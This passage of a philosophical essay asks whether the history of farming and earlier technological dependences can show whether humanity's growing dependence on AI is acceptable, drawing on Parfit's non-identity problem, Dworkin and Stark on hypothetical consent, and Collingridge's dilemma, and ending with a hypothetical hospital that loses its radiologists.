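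Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Most people in 1750 might have preferred life in 1750, and most people in 1850 life in 1850, so counting preferences would not show which was better. The philosopher Brian Barry, reviewing Elster's book for the London Review of Books in 1983, thought he had reached this conclusion too quickly. Barry imagined asking a man in 1850 whether he would rather be in the position of Joe Higgins, who lived a century earlier. The man might reply that Higgins's life looked tough, but that it would probably have been all right if he had grown up as Higgins. Barry also denied that adapting preferences to circumstances is irrational. The fox who calls the grapes sour may be deceiving himself, but Barry saw no reason why people in 1850 shouldn't care more for knick-knacks and less for poaching than people in 1750 did, since they had simply acquired a taste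 for what was available.

Barry seems right that such people are not being foolish. But even when people adapt sensibly, their approval is just as hard to use as evidence, because neither the man in 1850 nor the fox knows what he would have thought if things had gone the other way.

Some evidence is less affected by people adapting their preferences to their circumstances. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* notes that people can report more well-being than their circumstances warrant, and we can check those circumstances separately. Myers's best evidence is of this kind, because we can measure whether children survive without relying on people's preferences. People who have lived both ways are also better judges than people who have known only one, and for the next few decades many adults will have learned to write, drive and look things up before AI did these things for them.

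A loss of independence would be harder to detect than a rise in child deaths. According to Barry, Elster takes frustrated wants as evidence of autonomy, because someone who still wants what he can't have has not adjusted his wants to fit his situation. On that view, a population fully content with its dependence on AI would be more worrying than one that complained about it.

### People who owe their lives to farming

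Myers's question has a further difficulty. If his ancestors had gone on foraging, he would never have existed, so he would not have had a better or a worse life.

Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, notes that each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, so a child conceived a month earlier or later would have been somebody else. Anything that affects when people meet, marry or conceive therefore affects who is born. In his paper on energy policy, Parfit mentions a British miners' strike in 1974 that ended television broadcasts an hour early and so changed the timing of thousands of conceptions. He argues that a century or two after a policy alters everyday life, everyone in the community will be someone who would not otherwise have been born. He asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Surely none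 of us could say that we would have been born if nobody had invented farming.

If a woman's life is worth living, and she would never have existed without farming, the adoption of farming cannot have made her worse off. A farmer in 3000 BC with bad teeth and a sore back might wish that her ancestors had kept to hunting and gathering. But if they had, a different woman with better teeth would have been born instead of her.

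This result seems reassuring, but it also makes our gratitude less useful. Parfit describes a British politician who welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. A man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote angrily to *The Times*. He said that their early years had been hard but that he was now glad to be alive, and he resented the implication that his mother should not have had him. Parfit thinks the politician did imply this, and was right. The man has nothing to complain of, but if his mother had waited, she could have given some other child a better start. Similarly, Myers can be glad to be alive even if it would have been better had his ancestors kept foraging.

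Parfit also imagines a community that uses up its resources to live slightly better for two centuries, after which people live much worse for many centuries. Those later people would not have existed if the community had conserved its resources, so depletion is worse for nobody. Parfit thinks the fall in their quality of life still counts against depletion just as heavily as if the same people would have lived either way. People who drifted into a harmful dependence on AI could not excuse themselves by saying that their great-great-grandchildren would otherwise never have been born.

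To explain this, Parfit proposes that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if they have a lower quality of life than the people who would have lived instead. That principle cannot settle whether farming was bad, because farming greatly increased the number of people. He wanted a wider principle, Theory X, to cover such cases, but he never found one that satisfied him.

The non-identity argument also does not apply to harm to people who already exist. Farmers who took over a valley harmed the foragers living there. A girl already at school will be the same person whether or not she learns to write an essay by herself, so if she never learns, she has lost something in the ordinary sense. The faster dependence on AI forms, the more of the people it affects will already be alive.

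### What informed foragers would have agreed to

We could appeal to hypothetical consent and argue that it doesn't matter that nobody asked the first farmers, because they would have said yes if they had known about antibiotics and central heating. The best-known objection to such appeals comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, in *The Original Position* (1973). John Rawls had argued for certain principles of justice on the ground that people would choose them if they did not know their own talents and tastes. Dworkin was willing to grant that they would, but he wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all" and asked why it should bind anyone who had made no such choice.

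In one of his examples, the owner of a painting does not know on Monday that it is valuable and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out. It would be absurd for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday because he would have agreed on Monday. Similarly, most people who tried a chatbot in 2022 might have agreed to almost any terms, but that does not commit them to those terms once they know what they are giving up.

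Dworkin adds that it matters why someone would have agreed. A poker player might have accepted a bad rule rather than miss the game. He can admit this later and say he was lucky that nobody proposed the rule. An employee who would have agreed to any use of AI to keep his job could say much the same.

The question of whether a forager would have consented to farming is unclear, because she could answer yes or no depending on what she knows and whom she cares about. If we tell her about antibiotics, we should also tell her about the bad harvests, tax collectors and epidemics that came first. Medicine that arrives eleven thousand years later won't matter to her if she cares only about her own life. If she cares about all her descendants, she has to weigh hundreds of generations against one another, and philosophers have not worked out how to do that.

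Cynthia Stark's *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) defends hypothetical consent against Dworkin's objection that it does not bind people as a promise does. Stark calls this "the standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it. She replies that most moral rules bind us whether or not we have agreed to them. People must not hurt their neighbours, for example, even if they never promised not to. The objection therefore fails if hypothetical consent is meant to show which rules are justified. Similarly, in politics, Stark separates whether a state's authority is legitimate from whether its citizens have a duty to obey.

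Her defence fits these cases fairly well, since nobody claims that foragers were obliged to grow wheat for anyone. We might ask whether everybody under a dependence, including the people who do worst, could reasonably accept it. A captive weaver in Uruk would have had good reasons to reject hers. Dworkin could reply that the weaver's reasons are what count, and that imagining her refusal adds nothing to them. Even so, imagining it might stop us from thinking only of the landowner who got the copper.

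Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent can help to justify treating an unconscious patient, whom a doctor can't ask. Nobody could have asked foragers about life in cities, but we can ask people in 2026 whether they agree to depend on AI.

### Whether consent makes an outcome better

Suppose two towns get identical reservoirs. In the first, a large majority votes in favour. In the second, officials build the reservoir without asking anyone. The water tastes and costs the same in both towns. Are people in the first town any better off?

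One answer is that people in the second town live just as well, though they have a grievance against their officials, who may owe them an apology or compensation. On this view, consent affects whether a decision is legitimate, not how good its result is. Most people judge the past this way. Researchers who want to know whether maize was good for the people of Dickson Mounds examine their teeth, and evidence that those people had voted to grow it would not change the researchers' conclusions.

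Others would say that running one's own life is part of living well. A woman whose parents choose her husband may end up with the man she would have picked, and still have missed something by not picking him. Krook's objection to a wise and kindly AI adviser depends on a similar idea. If the same holds for civilizations, one that drifts into comfortable dependence loses something of value that it would have kept by choosing that dependence. Ord's definition of existential catastrophe could accommodate this loss, since humanity's potential might include directing its own future.

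The point about marriage applies less obviously to a vote. The woman would have made the whole decision herself, but each voter in a town of ten thousand makes only a tiny part of the town's decision, and those who voted against the reservoir get it anyway. A single ballot therefore gives a voter little of whatever is valuable in shaping one's own life.

After fifty years most residents of both towns are too young to have had any say, so the difference between the towns has nearly gone. By then it matters more whether residents can still drain the reservoir or replace the officials who run it. People who care only about how well lives go have reason to value that power because it lets the town correct mistakes. People who think self-direction is good in itself can value it too, because it puts the grandchildren in charge of something their grandparents decided.

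The two views lead to different judgments about a dependence that is pleasant and permanent. If people lost control over AI for good but went on living well, those who value self-direction would count it as a serious loss. Those who don't would have to ask how much better life could have been. The history of farming can't settle this disagreement, because farming took away one way of life but left people able to hold assemblies, overthrow kings and, much later, vote.

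### How AI differs from the earlier cases

Dependence on AI may form within a few decades. In the example of the population ratchet, foragers had about 690 years before they could no longer go back, and even with fertiliser, reaching that point took most of a lifetime. A faster change leaves less time to notice problems, but it also means that people who remember the old way are still around to judge the new one and teach what they know, whereas nobody in Neolithic Germany had living relatives who remembered life before farming.

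People can also foresee dependence on AI. The first farmers had no example to study, whereas anyone thinking about AI can study farming, fertiliser and the telephone. *Artificial Canaries* proposes watching for early signs of AI advances whose effects would be large and hard to reverse, so that governments can prepare and the public can take part. Foresight also changes how much blame people deserve. A forager who set aside a basket of barley could not have predicted that farming would lead to landlords. If people now drift into a harmful dependence on AI after decades of books about it, they will be more like Parfit's drunk driver.

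The older dependences are deeper in one respect. Billions of people would run short of food if the ammonia plants stopped, while losing every chatbot tomorrow would inconvenience many people for about a week. AI so far has no equivalent of the population ratchet, in which a technology allows a population to grow larger than it could feed without it, but that may change.

Unlike wheat, AI systems can make decisions, such as who should get a loan, and this difference weakens the reassuring argument most. Mathias Risse's *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy* draws on Langdon Winner's idea that technologies can be political in two ways. Some can support different patterns of power, as a road network can help poor people get to work or leave them stranded. Others suit only certain patterns, and Winner's best-known example is the atomic bomb, which requires a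 strict chain of command. At present AI looks more like the roads, since the same model can help a patient appeal against her insurer or help the insurer reject her claim.

People who depend on roads still decide where to build the next one. The older dependences turned out as well as they did largely because people kept working on them. People eventually built sewers when crowded towns bred disease, and they sometimes forced rulers who abused their power to accept limits. These corrections took far too long, but the people who suffered, or somebody acting for them, could find out what was wrong and change it. If people come to rely on AI to find the faults, weigh the remedies and carry them out, they may be unable to correct their dependence on AI in the same way. This need not happen, since AI could also help people discover problems sooner. But the history of farming and states is a record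 of people making the corrections themselves, so we can't use it to judge how things go when they don't.

### Why people learn too late

In most of the cases in the table, people understood what they were accepting only when it was too late to refuse. Collingridge's dilemma, which the Amish escaped in the case of the telephone, explains why. Demos Helsinki, a Finnish think tank, points out that at first only a technology's developers, if anyone, know its likely effects. Everyone else finds out by living with it, and meanwhile they rearrange their work, training and buildings around it, which takes away their alternatives.

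The legal scholar Shen Wei (2026), in *AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension*, argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because developers revise it quickly, its workings are hard to see, it spreads easily from one sector to another, and a failure in one system can set off others. By the time a regulator understands one model, everyone may be using the next. And if the same few models run hospitals, banks and schools, giving up those models means changing all three at once.

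A dependence can become hard to reverse before its harms are discovered, as an example with invented numbers shows. A hospital has 40 radiologists, whose careers last 30 years and whose ages are evenly spread. It starts to read scans with AI and stops hiring. It would need at least 20 radiologists to read its scans without AI, and after 15 years it has exactly 20 left. Suppose the AI tends to miss a slow-growing cancer. Patients take ten years to fall ill, and researchers take another six to trace the cause. By then the hospital has fewer than 19 radiologists, and training more takes years and requires experienced teachers.

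The hospital could try to learn sooner, for example by having people re-read a sample of scans every month. It could also lose its radiologists more slowly. If it had kept hiring at half the old rate, the number of radiologists would have levelled off at 20, and it could have switched the AI off whenever the bad news came. The Amish do something similar when they wait to see how a device affects another district. But the hospital would have spent sixteen years paying radiologists it did not seem to need, while a rival let its own go and spent the money on something patients could see.
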